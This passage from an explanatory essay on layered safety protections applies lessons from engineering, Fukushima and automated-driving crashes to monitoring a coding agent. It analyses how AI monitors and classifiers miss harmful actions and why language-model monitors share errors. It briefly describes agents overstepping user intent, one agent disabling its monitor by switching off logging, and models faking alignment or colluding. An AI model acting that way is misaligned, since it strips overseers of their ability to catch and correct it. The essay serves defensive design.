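In the calculation, the monitor flags 95% of the harmful actions *that the check missed*, so its conditional miss rate is 5%. A supplier is more likely to quote the monitor's score on a general set of harmful actions, which can be very different.

Suppose the monitor flags 95% of all 10,000 harmful actions and misses 500. If its misses are unrelated to the check's, about 50 of them will be among the 1,000 that got past the check, and the earlier result holds. But some actions are hard for both programs to recognise. In the worst case, all 500 are among the 1,000. The monitor's overall rate is still 95%, but it flags only half of the actions that the company installed it to catch, and after the 80% response, 600 take effect instead of 240.

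The company can measure the conditional rate directly by running the check on a set of harmful actions, keeping those it misses, and testing the monitor on only those. This needs a large test set, because a check that misses 10% leaves only 100 usable cases out of every 1,000.

The leadership group applies similar reasoning to people who check each other's work at fuel depots. Before claiming any benefit from a second person, analysts have to explain why that person would notice an error that the first did not. For instance, if a worker points out which valve to check, a supervisor may correctly confirm that it is closed without noticing that it is the wrong valve. If analysts cannot give a good reason, they should claim no risk reduction from the second check.

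Anthropic's account of its classifier's mistakes shows where such a reason might come from. In most of the misses that staff examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user might have asked the agent to "clean up" some proposed changes without agreeing to let it overwrite the project's history. A second monitor that reads the same conversation and applies the same test may well make the same mistake. A monitor that flags every attempt to overwrite shared history, regardless of consent, would catch more of these cases, but it would also interrupt users who had agreed.

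Test sets can also mislead when their cases differ from the ones a monitor needs to catch. Anthropic found that its classifier missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside, but 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. The two sets contain different kinds of action, so we can't infer from the gap how much harder real cases are in general. The 17% is also imprecise because there were so few real cases. Even if they were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 9% and 30%. Still, the 17%, which Anthropic called "the honest number", is the more useful figure for a company worried about an overeager agent.

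### Time to irreversible harm

An alarm prevents harm only if detection and response together finish before the harm becomes irreversible. The leadership group divides the response into observing the alarm, diagnosing the problem, planning what to do and doing it. It advises analysts to allow for the worst case, such as a new operator or an experienced one who has never seen that alarm. On a well-run site, most experienced operators may never have seen it, because it rarely sounds.

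Engineers can sometimes satisfy the condition by setting the alarm to go off earlier. In one of the group's examples, petrol enters a 20-metre tank at up to 1,200 cubic metres an hour, and an automatic trip takes two minutes to stop the flow. Up to 40 cubic metres can enter in that time and raise the level by eight centimetres, so the trip has to act at least that far below the top. If the response took 20 minutes, the margin would have to be 80 centimetres.

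The time the coding-agent company has to respond to an alarm depends on the action. If the agent writes harmful code and a developer reviews all changes the next morning before release, the company can take an hour to handle the alarm. Anthropic lets Claude Code edit files inside a project without consulting the classifier, because developers can review those edits in the version control history. But a payment to a fraudulent supplier may be impossible to recover once the bank has sent it.

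A single average can hide this difference. Suppose that 800 of the 1,000 harmful actions that get past the check are code changes and 200 are payments, and that the monitor flags 95% of each. Engineers act in time on every code alarm but on none of the payment alarms. Overall, they act in time on 80% of alarms, as in the first calculation, and adding the monitor prevents 76% of the harmful actions. The 240 that still take effect are 40 code changes and all 200 payments.

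The company therefore needs a separate calculation for each kind of harm, as chemical engineers do for each accident. For payments, it could set the alarm earlier, as with the tank, so that it goes off when the agent adds a new payee. It could also keep human approval for payments and drop it only for code.

### False alarms

Suppose the monitor also wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless actions. With 990,000 harmless actions a year, that produces 4,950 false alarms, in addition to the 950 harmful actions it correctly flags. Leaving aside commands that the check has already blocked, engineers receive 5,900 alarms a year, of which about 16% are real.

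Even at a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, most alarms are false, because nearly 1,000 harmless actions reach the monitor for every harmful one. The share of alarms that are real falls further as the agent becomes safer. If only 1,000 of its million actions were harmful instead of 10,000, the same check and monitor would produce 95 real alarms and 4,995 false ones, so fewer than 2% would be real.

At ten minutes each, 5,900 alarms would take about 980 hours a year, roughly half of one engineer's working time. Some would arrive at night and at weekends. HSE warns plant designers not to present more alarms than an operator can act on, and not to raise alarms that don't deserve the operator's attention. If the company's engineers stop trusting the alarms, the 80% response rate will fall.

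The company can reduce false alarms by setting the monitor to flag only more suspicious actions, but the monitor will then miss more harmful ones. Anthropic's two-stage classifier shows this trade-off. Its fast first stage errs towards blocking, and its slower second stage reconsiders the actions the first flagged. The first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of real overeager ones. Adding the second stage cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%.

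If the coding-agent company's monitor had the same rates on the actions that reach it, the more cautious setting would flag 934 of the 1,000 harmful actions instead of 830. It would also raise about 84,000 false alarms a year instead of about 4,000. That is about 770 extra false alarms for each extra harmful action flagged.

Whether this is too many alarms depends on who handles them. When Anthropic's classifier blocks a harmless action, the agent usually finds another way to do the task, so a false alarm causes little disruption. The coding-agent company's alarms go to an engineer, so it can handle far fewer. It might stop more harm with a less sensitive monitor. Suppose a higher alarm threshold flags 85% of the harmful actions that reach the monitor and 0.1% of the harmless ones. Engineers would then receive 1,840 alarms a year, about five a day. If this let them act in time on 95% of the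 flagged harmful actions, they would stop about 81% of the harmful actions instead of 76%.

But for a million-dollar payment, even 770 false alarms may be acceptable. The company can use a sensitive setting for the few actions that could do great damage and a less sensitive one for the rest.

### Finding what the monitor missed

A company can easily count false alarms because somebody has to deal with them. It can't learn its conditional miss rate from its alarms alone, because misses don't trigger any.

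Developers can look for misses by comparing the monitor's alarms with problems that people noticed. OpenAI said that the monitor on its internal coding agents had flagged every interaction that employees separately reported, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand. This is encouraging, but employees may also miss an action subtle enough for the monitor to miss. Anthropic's 52 real cases have the same weakness, because they came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards.

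A random audit avoids this problem. Reviewers pick unflagged actions at random and examine each one carefully, without the time pressure of a live alarm. If they find harmful actions in the sample, they can scale up the number to estimate how many the monitor missed in total. The conditional miss rate is the estimated number of misses divided by the sum of the estimated misses and the real alarms.

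Misses are hard to measure because they are rare. In the coding-agent example, only 50 of about 985,000 unflagged actions are harmful, so an audit of 10,000 would probably find one or none. As a rule of thumb, reviewers who find no harmful actions in a random sample can be 95% confident that the true rate is below three divided by the sample size. Finding none in 10,000 would therefore still allow for about 300 missed actions among the 985,000, six times the real number.

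The company can get a better estimate by auditing the actions most likely to cause harm more heavily. Suppose that all 50 misses are among the 50,000 unflagged actions that move money, send data outside or delete shared files. A random sample of 3,000 of these would find about three misses, which suggests 50 in total and a conditional miss rate of 5%. With so few finds, the true rate could still be anywhere from about 1% to 13%, which is too wide a range to tell whether the monitor is good enough. The company should also audit a smaller sample of the other actions, in case it is wrong about where the harm is.

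## When do layers of protection fail together?

The coding-agent company can multiply the miss rates of its check and its monitor only if their misses are independent. Software engineers once hoped to get this kind of independence through N-version programming, in which several teams write a program from the same specification without talking to each other, and the system runs all the programs and takes the majority answer. If each program fails once in 1,000 cases and the failures are independent, any given two will fail on the same case about once in a million cases.

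### The Knight and Leveson experiment

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program for a simple anti-missile system, which reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a shared set could have removed the same faults from all of them.

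Knight and Leveson then ran every program on one million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a 28th program, which had already passed through several million tests. Individually, the 27 programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. If the programs had failed independently at these rates, two or more would have failed together on about 127 inputs. Instead, this happened on 1,255 inputs, and on two of those, eight programs failed at once.

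The common faults affected programs from both universities, so the students' backgrounds do not explain them. Some parts of the problem were easy to get wrong. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one student forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times. The first failed every time the second did, so it would have been useless as a backup for the second against this fault.

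Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students rejected the result. They argued that the programs came from a casual classroom exercise with too little testing, and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. In their later study, they had found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before the programs were accepted.

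In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that identical faults are the wrong thing to count, because two different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. The UCLA team had published no failure rates and had not tested whether failures were independent. Knight and Leveson also cited a NASA experiment, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, which used 20 programs and a development method close to the one their critics recommended. According to Knight and Leveson, the researchers on that experiment, who included one of the critics, also rejected the assumption that programs fail independently.

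Knight and Leveson make the stronger case, partly because their claim was narrow. They said that independence did not hold for the problem they tested, and that other programs might behave differently. Their programs were only a few hundred lines long, and most of the students who wrote them had less than a year's experience outside their degrees.

Redundancy still improved reliability on average in Knight and Leveson's experiment. When they combined their programs in threes and took the majority answer, the average trio was about ten times as reliable as the average single program (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001, *Modelling software design diversity*). But some trios were less reliable than some single programs, so a company cannot assume its own combination will do as well as the average.

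### Hard cases are hard for every layer

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed why programs can fail together even when their programmers have no contact. The same reasoning applies to a check and a monitor.

Call the chance that a randomly chosen layer fails on a particular case the *difficulty* of that case, *d*. If two layers are developed independently, the chance that both fail on that case is *d* × *d*. The overall chance that both fail is therefore the average of *d*² across all cases. The variance of *d*, which measures how much difficulty varies from case to case, is the average of *d*² minus the square of the average *d*. Rearranging this gives:

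chance that both fail = (average failure rate)² + variance of difficulty

The first term is what independence predicts. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every case is equally hard.

Suppose that each layer fails on 55% of the hardest tenth of cases and 5% of the rest. The average failure rate is 0.10 × 0.55 + 0.90 × 0.05, or 10%, so independence predicts that both layers fail in 1% of cases. The actual figure is:

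0.10 × 0.55² + 0.90 × 0.05² = 0.03025 + 0.00225 = 0.0325, or 3.25%.

If these were the company's check and monitor, 325 of its 10,000 harmful actions would get past both, compared with 100 if the two failed independently. The monitor misses 10% of all harmful actions, but its conditional miss rate, the share it misses among those the check lets through, is 32.5%. The conditional rate is higher because the check catches a larger share of easy cases than hard ones, so hard cases make up 55% of the harmful actions that reach the monitor, compared with 10% of all harmful actions.

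A third layer of the same kind would help even less. All three would fail in about 1.7% of cases, so the third would miss roughly half of the harmful actions that reached it. Each further layer would also stop at most about half of the remaining harmful actions, because nearly all of those would be hard.

Eckhardt and Lee calculated how much this could matter for majority voting. They assumed that programs fail on average twice in 10,000 cases and that difficulty is concentrated in a small share of inputs. To fail less than once in a billion cases, a system would need five programs if they failed independently, but 17 under their model. The 17 is only an illustration, because they had no data on real difficulty and chose a distribution that seemed plausible. Such data would be very hard to get for systems this reliable, and Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification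 of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence when failures have to be that rare.

Layers work better together when the cases that are hard for one are not the ones that are hard for another. Littlewood and colleagues describe a later model in which developers deliberately use different methods, so cases that are hard for one program need not be hard for another. The variance in the formula then becomes a covariance, which can be negative. Suppose that a tenth of cases are still hard for the company's check and a tenth are still hard for its monitor, but the two tenths do not overlap. Both then fail on the same case only 0.75% of the time, which is less often than if their failures were independent.

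The check and the monitor might fail separately if the check judges what a command means while the monitor measures how much data leaves the network. A cleverly worded request could fool the check without making the outgoing file any smaller, so the monitor could still detect the transfer. A theft of two lines of text might escape the monitor, but the check could still recognise the command.

### The beta factor

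Engineers who work with pumps and generators use a simpler method. They estimate a *beta factor*, the share of a component's failures that have a cause which also disables its duplicates. Suppose a backup generator fails to start one time in 100 and the beta factor is 5%. The chance that two such generators both fail is:

0.05 × 0.01 + (0.95 × 0.01)² = 0.0005 + 0.00009 = 0.00059, or about once in 1,700 attempts.

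If the two generators failed independently, both would fail together once in 10,000 times. Most of the remaining risk comes from shared causes, and adding a third or fourth generator would not reduce that part. The operator would do better to lower the beta factor, for example by putting the generators in different buildings or having different people maintain them.

Beta factors between about 1% and 10% are common for hardware. In the earlier example with hard and easy cases, the beta factor would have to be about 27% for both layers to fail together 3.25% of the time. A software company that borrowed a typical hardware value could therefore greatly underestimate how often both layers fail together.

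The beta factor also depends on records of past failures, so it can leave out a shared cause that has not yet occurred. In March 2011 an earthquake cut the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan off from the electricity grid. The reactors that were running shut down and the emergency generators started, as the designers had intended. Less than an hour later, a tsunami about 14 metres high hit the plant, whose defences were built for one of about six metres. Fuel melted in three reactors after the tsunami disabled most of the generators, the equipment that distributed their power and, at some reactors, the batteries.

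The plant had some diversity in its generators. Most needed seawater for cooling, but three used air. Two of these were in a separate building and survived the flood, but the flood disabled the basement electrical panels that carried their power. The third, at reactor 6, still had working connections and supplied power to reactors 5 and 6.

The earthquake and tsunami also weakened the later levels of defence. Workers struggled to vent the containments without power. The nearby emergency centre, which was supposed to coordinate the response outside the plant, lost power and communications, and staff later had to abandon it because of radiation. Fukushima had many safeguards, and an inspector would have had to trace the cables to the basement, not just count the safeguards, to find their shared weakness.

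### Alignment techniques with the same weaknesses

AI developers rely partly on training to make their models safe, and they often combine several techniques. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, ask whether these techniques would fail under the same conditions. They compare seven techniques with seven general ways to fail:

- The technique costs so much that developers do not use it.
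- AI capabilities become very high, or jump suddenly.
- Models learn early in training to pretend to be aligned.
- AI systems collude with each other.
- Training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave more widely.
- Judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it.
- Good behaviour in training carries over badly to new situations.

| Technique | What it does | Failure modes that apply, out of seven |
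|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | Trains a model towards answers that people rate highly | 5 |
| AI feedback | Uses ratings from another model, based on written principles | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | Trains a capable model on a weaker supervisor's judgements | 6 |
| Debate | Has two AI systems argue in front of a human judge | 5, and 1 unclear |
| Representation engineering | Finds and changes patterns inside a model that correspond to ideas such as honesty | 2 |
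| Scientist AI | Builds a system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals | 1, and 2 unclear |
| Iterated amplification | Has a person split hard tasks into parts for weaker AI systems, then trains stronger systems on the results | 2 |

Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation share five failure modes, so a developer who uses all three gets much less protection than three independent techniques would give. These three are also the cheapest to add to current training methods. Scientist AI and iterated amplification avoid most of the failure modes, but Dung and Mai think developers may be unwilling to pay for them. Debate and representation engineering complement each other well because bad generalisation is the only failure mode they share.

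Dung and Mai call their analysis "highly exploratory and uncertain", and they support it with argument, not experiments of their own. The counts do not show how likely each failure is, and the table and the text sometimes disagree. The table marks iterated amplification as not prone to deception or collusion, for example, but the text says it may be prone to both. The overlap between the three cheap techniques is more convincing, because they all adjust a model in similar ways after the same kind of initial training.

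Dung and Mai leave monitoring out of the comparison and suggest that it could add protection because it works differently. This is less true when the monitor is a language model, because a developer who trained both the agent and the monitor with human feedback may have given them the same weaknesses.

### How often do language models make the same mistakes?

Language models have made extra layers of protection cheap. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that people have begun to generate many versions of a program from one specification, which used to cost too much. A company can add a second or third AI monitor just as easily, but the benefit depends on whether the models make different mistakes.

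*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. It measures how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Among 71 models answering 14,042 questions, pairs did so 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models answering 12,032 questions, most of which had more answer options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

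Models agreed on wrong answers more often when they came from the same company or shared an underlying architecture. More accurate models also agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies. The overlap was not always predictable from the models' names. A Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

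These percentages are not conditional miss rates. A monitor usually labels an action either harmful or harmless, so any two monitors that miss the same harmful action have made the same mistake. The company needs to know how often its monitors miss the same actions, which Kim and colleagues' main measure leaves out.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a measure that is closer to what the company needs. It compares how often two models agree with how often independent models of the same accuracy would agree:

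similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A score of zero means that the models agree no more than independent ones would, and a score of one means that they always agree. The full version also accounts for the models' confidence. Two monitors that each miss 10% of harmful actions would agree on 82% of those actions by chance. If both miss 3.25% of the actions, as in the example with hard and easy cases, they agree 86.5% of the time and score 0.25. At a score of 0.5, both would miss 5.5%, so the second monitor would also miss more than half of what the first missed.

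Goel and colleagues used this measure to test AI judges. Nine models judged the answers of 39 models to 8,707 questions without seeing the correct answers. Every judge gave higher marks to models that were more similar to it, even after the researchers allowed for the models' accuracy. One of Alibaba's Qwen models judged a smaller Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a Llama model from Meta to be right 67% of the time, although the Llama model did better on a multiple-choice version of the test. Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

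*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Human forecasters also tend to err together when an event surprises everyone, but the paper puts the usual correlation between their errors at only 0.1 to 0.3. If two monitors each missed 10% of cases and their misses were correlated at 0.77, the second would catch only about a fifth of what the first missed.

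*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gives a more direct example of wasted redundancy. A majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best model alone. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but correct models were often outvoted. Eckhardt and Lee predicted this in 1985 by showing that voting makes things worse on any case that most voters get wrong.

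A company can avoid this by letting any one monitor raise an alarm. In the Colombian test, that would be like accepting the one correct answer instead of the majority's. But nobody knows in advance which model is right, so the company would also have to handle every monitor's false alarms.

All these studies used questions or forecasts instead of an agent's commands, and the models in the 2025 studies are now old, so the exact numbers are a poor guide to a current monitor. But better models tended to make more similar mistakes, which gives no reason to expect newer models' mistakes to be independent.

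### Monitors from the agent's own family

A company may want to build its monitor on the same model as the agent because that model is already approved and paid for. But if the agent deletes a folder after misclassifying its files as temporary, the monitor may make the same mistake. In Kim and colleagues' larger dataset, pairs of models from the same company agreed on wrong answers about seven percentage points more often than other pairs, and a shared architecture added about eight more.

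A monitor from another company should therefore help, but probably less than buyers hope, since unrelated models still agreed about 40% of the time. A layer that is not a language model may help more, such as a fixed limit on how many files the agent can delete in an hour. The deploying company still needs to measure the conditional miss rate of whichever layer it adds.

Asking a model to judge its own actions causes a further problem. According to *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026), models rate an action as less harmful when it appears as their own previous turn in the conversation. The effect is strongest when the model actually produced the action. Merely telling a model that an action was its own makes little difference. A company that has to use the same model should therefore show it the action in a new conversation, even though continuing the old one is cheaper.

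This bias is also easy to miss in testing because it often appears only when the model judges actions it has just taken. A test on a fixed set of recorded actions could therefore make the monitor look better than it is.

The company needs another observer to detect what the monitor might overlook, because asking the monitor is not enough. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) argues formally that if two situations look identical to a system, nothing it reports about them can reveal the difference. For example, if a log records only file names, a monitor that reads it cannot distinguish a harmless upload from a stolen database with the same name, but a program that inspects the contents can.

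### Dependencies to look for

Using different models does not help if both layers rely on something else that can fail. The company should trace what each layer needs in order to work, as the inspector at Fukushima would have had to trace the cables:

- **Model.** If the check and the monitor use the same model, one misleading document may fool both. An update to that model can also change both on the same day.
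- **Training data.** Models from different suppliers may have learned from the same websites, and may know equally little about a new or obscure tool.
- **Infrastructure.** One cloud account or login service may run both layers. If it goes down, the agent should stop too.
- **Logs.** If both layers read the same log, at least one should also get information elsewhere, for example from network traffic.
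- **Staff.** The same engineer may set the thresholds for both layers and answer the alarms from both. A mistaken idea about what is dangerous will then affect everything.
- **Budget.** In a bad quarter, managers may switch the check to a cheaper model and have the monitor read only a sample of the log.

The agent can also be a shared dependency. Suppose the company asks it to speed up a slow system. The agent finds that logging takes up much of the time and turns it off, which disables the monitor even though the agent did not intend to escape supervision. The company should keep the monitor's code, settings and passwords where the agent cannot change them. A separate program should also raise an alarm if the monitor stops working, since a lack of alerts could mean either that the agent is behaving well or that the monitor is broken.

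### Can extra layers make a system less safe?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that safety devices can themselves cause accidents. He thought that in complex systems whose parts affect each other quickly, some failures will combine in unforeseen ways, and every added device creates more possible combinations. At the Fermi 1 reactor in Michigan in 1966, a metal plate added as a safety measure came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and some of the fuel melted.

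Adding a monitor to a coding agent could create new risks. The monitor needs access to everything the agent does, so an attacker who breaks into it may find customer data there. If the monitor can pause the agent, a false alarm might stop it halfway through a database change and leave the records worse than either the old or the new version. Developers may also review the agent's work less carefully because they expect the monitor to catch mistakes.

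Keeping layers independent also has drawbacks. According to Littlewood and colleagues, Boeing decided against using different software versions on its 777 airliner because this would have restricted the communication between software and system engineers that helped them catch errors in the requirements. Airbus did use different versions on several of its aircraft. Neither choice was obviously wrong, because a mistake in the requirements can make every version written from them fail.

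Perrow's objection is strongest against layers that are complicated and closely connected to the system they protect. A second AI monitor that reads the first one's reports, shares its database and can change the agent's instructions adds many new ways to fail, while a daily spending limit at the company's bank adds very few. The limit needs no information from the agent, its rule fits in one sentence, and staff can test it with a single payment. Simple layers are also easier to analyse, and it is possible to prove limits on how some simple monitors will behave.

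A simple layer catches fewer kinds of harm. The spending limit would not stop the theft of customer data or a fraudulent payment below the limit. The company will probably still want an AI monitor for actions no simple rule can recognise, but it should add the simple limits first. Before adding another AI monitor, it should check that the new one catches enough of what the existing layers miss to justify the extra complexity.

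## What happens when the fallback is a person?

An operator who doubts that another automated layer would help may rely on a person instead. The person watches the system, or waits for an alarm, and takes over if something goes wrong. Users of coding agents do a version of this job when they respond to approval prompts. People handle unfamiliar problems better than most automatic checks, but they are bad at staying alert for something that rarely happens.

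### Why people miss rare failures

The psychologist Norman Mackworth studied this problem for the Royal Air Force, whose radar operators were missing signals on long watches. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), he asked people to watch a pointer that moved around a blank dial one step a second and occasionally jumped two steps. They missed about 16% of these jumps in the first half hour and about a quarter or more in each of the next three half hours.

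People watch even less carefully when a machine is already doing the job. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh showed this in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993). Students steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges. They noticed about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about four-fifths when it kept changing. Students who only had to watch the gauges noticed nearly all the failures, so much of the problem came from having other work and a machine that seemed not to need checking.

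The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reviewed the wider research for its accident report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). It concluded that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures and get worse as failures become rarer.

A more reliable system can cause more harm if its operator becomes complacent. Suppose a system fails 100 times a year and its operator catches 80 of the failures, leaving 20 uncaught. Engineers then halve the failures to 50, but the operator grows complacent and catches only 20, leaving 30 uncaught. If the engineers instead cut the failures to 10, the new system does less harm than the old one even if the operator catches none of them.

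A person who notices a failure or hears an alarm still has to work out what is happening. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton asked 26 people in a driving simulator to take back control when there was no emergency, and the drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. A designer who plans for the average driver will leave the slower ones too little time. In *Transition to manual* (2014), Merat and colleagues also found that drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again after taking over.

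Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that designers automate the routine work and leave people the cases the machine can't handle, so operators get little practice and then face the hardest problems. An engineer who has not read the coding agent's work for a month may need most of an hour to understand what it was doing when the alarm sounded.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

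On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself. One operator sat behind the wheel, and her job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

Volvo had fitted the car with a collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but both switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. According to the NTSB, the two companies considered Volvo's systems incompatible with Uber's because their radars used the same frequencies and Volvo had not designed the brakes to choose between commands from two sources.

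Uber's own system did not do everything Volvo's could. When it detected an emergency that needed hard braking, it waited one second to guard against false alarms and to let the operator take over. It then braked hard only if that could prevent the crash. If hard braking could only make the crash less severe, the system sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually.

Uber had also reduced the crew in each car from two people to one. Until autumn 2017, a second employee sat in the passenger seat, followed the car's path on a laptop and noted unusual events. Uber then had the driver take the notes on a simpler tablet. This let Uber run more cars with the same staff. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as GM's Cruise, used two people per car.

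Each of these decisions left more to the operator, but Uber rarely checked whether its operators were paying attention. A camera in the car faced the operator, but supervisors seldom looked at the video unless someone had reported a problem. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 they identified 18 operators who had broken the company's phone policy. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the others. Supervisors checked so rarely that they probably missed other violations. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed video of the Tempe operator, who had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode.

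On the night of the crash, she was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, once for 26.5 seconds without a break.

Uber's system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact. It classified her first as a vehicle, then variously as an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the system discarded her earlier positions, so it never predicted that she would cross the car's path. It recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, then began its one-second delay, and sounded the alert with about 0.2 seconds left. The operator had already looked up, but she began to steer only 0.02 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

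The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It also listed contributing factors, including Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to deal with complacency. It estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start responding.

Volvo later simulated the crash with its own safety systems switched on. In 17 of 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, emergency braking prevented the collision, and in the other three it cut the impact speed to below 10 mph. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing centre, recreated the crash on a closed track with a dummy, and the same model of Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly.

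Uber stopped testing on public roads after the crash. When it resumed in December 2018, it had restored the missing protections and added others.

| Protection | At the time of the crash | From December 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Volvo's warning and emergency braking | Off while Uber's system drove | On |
| Uber's response to an emergency | One-second wait, and no hard braking just to soften an impact | No wait, and hard braking even if it can only soften the impact |
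| People in the car | One | Two, with the second also watching the road |
| Checks on attention | Occasional video reviews | A chime and a report to the supervisor when the driver looks away for several seconds |
| Driving time | Up to 10 hours | Up to 4 hours a shift, with a break after 2 |
| Top speed in tests | 45 mph | 25 mph |

Uber fixed the incompatibility with Volvo's systems by moving its radars to another frequency and agreeing with Volvo which system's braking commands would take priority. The lower speed also helps the human fallback, because a car travels about 20 metres in a second at 45 mph but only 11 at 25 mph.

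Uber made many changes at once and limited its tests to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, so nobody can tell how much each measure helped. The NTSB said only that the second operator and the live monitoring began to address the failures of supervision. It was more definite that Uber had earlier removed layers of redundancy by switching off Volvo's systems without fully replacing them and by taking away the second operator.

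### Tesla's Autopilot recall

The NTSB can only make recommendations, but the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the US, can order a manufacturer to fix a defect. Its action on Tesla's Autopilot comes close to creating a legal duty to compensate for an unreliable human fallback.

Tesla's Autopilot keeps a car in its lane and at a set speed or distance from the car ahead, and the driver must supervise it constantly. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) covers 956 reported crashes. Investigators excluded 489, mostly because the data were insufficient, Autopilot was not in use or the other vehicle was at fault. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or at least hit less hard. In another 111, the driver had accidentally switched off the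 automatic steering and the car left the road. In the other 145, the car left the road in slippery conditions.

The investigators found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a role. They concluded that Autopilot encouraged drivers to trust it but had a "weak driver engagement system" to keep them attentive. The crashes show that drivers often failed to provide the supervision the design depended on, but the count does not show whether people crash more often with Autopilot than without it, because it leaves out how far they drove.

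In December 2023, before NHTSA closed its investigation, Tesla recalled 2,031,220 vehicles. No part had broken. The defect, as Tesla described it, was that the system's controls might be "insufficient to prevent driver misuse". The remedy was a software update that made several changes:

- It enlarged the warnings on some models and moved them closer to the driver's line of sight.
- It monitored drivers more closely just after they switched Autopilot on.
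- It demanded more attention near traffic lights and stop signs off the highway.
- It suspended Autopilot for a week if a driver repeatedly ignored warnings.
- It let drivers choose a simpler way of switching Autopilot on, which also made it more obvious when they had switched the steering off by accident.

In April 2024, NHTSA opened a query into whether the remedy was adequate. It had already counted 20 crashes in updated cars, including all three kinds of crash from the investigation. In a letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), the agency reported that with the cabin camera covered, its testers could find no difference in when the warnings began before and after the update. The simpler activation method was not the default in cars already on the road, and drivers who chose it could switch back, even while driving. Phil Koopman, who studies automated driving at Carnegie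 Mellon University, told Fortune (2024) that Tesla had tried to do "the least possible remedy".

The 20 crashes show that the update did not prevent every crash of the kind it was meant to address, but they don't show whether it prevented any. NHTSA therefore asked Tesla for the weekly miles driven on Autopilot with and without the update, and for the number of warnings drivers received. By January 2026, 2,007,492 cars had the update, almost 99% of those recalled, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). This is an excellent completion rate for a recall, but it measures only how many cars received the update.

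NHTSA has since taken up a related problem in Tesla's more advanced system, Full Self-Driving, which also needs a driver's supervision. The software is supposed to detect when glare, fog or dust has blinded its cameras and then warn the driver. NHTSA is investigating whether it does, and has listed nine crashes, one of them fatal. In March 2026 the agency moved the inquiry to a later stage and extended it to about 3.2 million vehicles, according to CNA's *US regulator ends probe into Tesla's 'actually smart summon' feature*. It will now examine whether the warning gives drivers "sufficient time to respond" (NHTSA, 2026), which the warning in Tempe came too late to do.

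A recall in China starting in September 2026 covers 2.74 million Teslas whose monitoring might not adequately warn drivers to watch the road. According to Asianet Newsable's *Tesla Issues Biggest Ever Recall In China* (2026), an update will use the cabin camera as well as the existing check for pressure on the steering wheel. The camera adds useful information because a driver can rest a hand on the wheel while reading a phone.

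### UN Regulation 171

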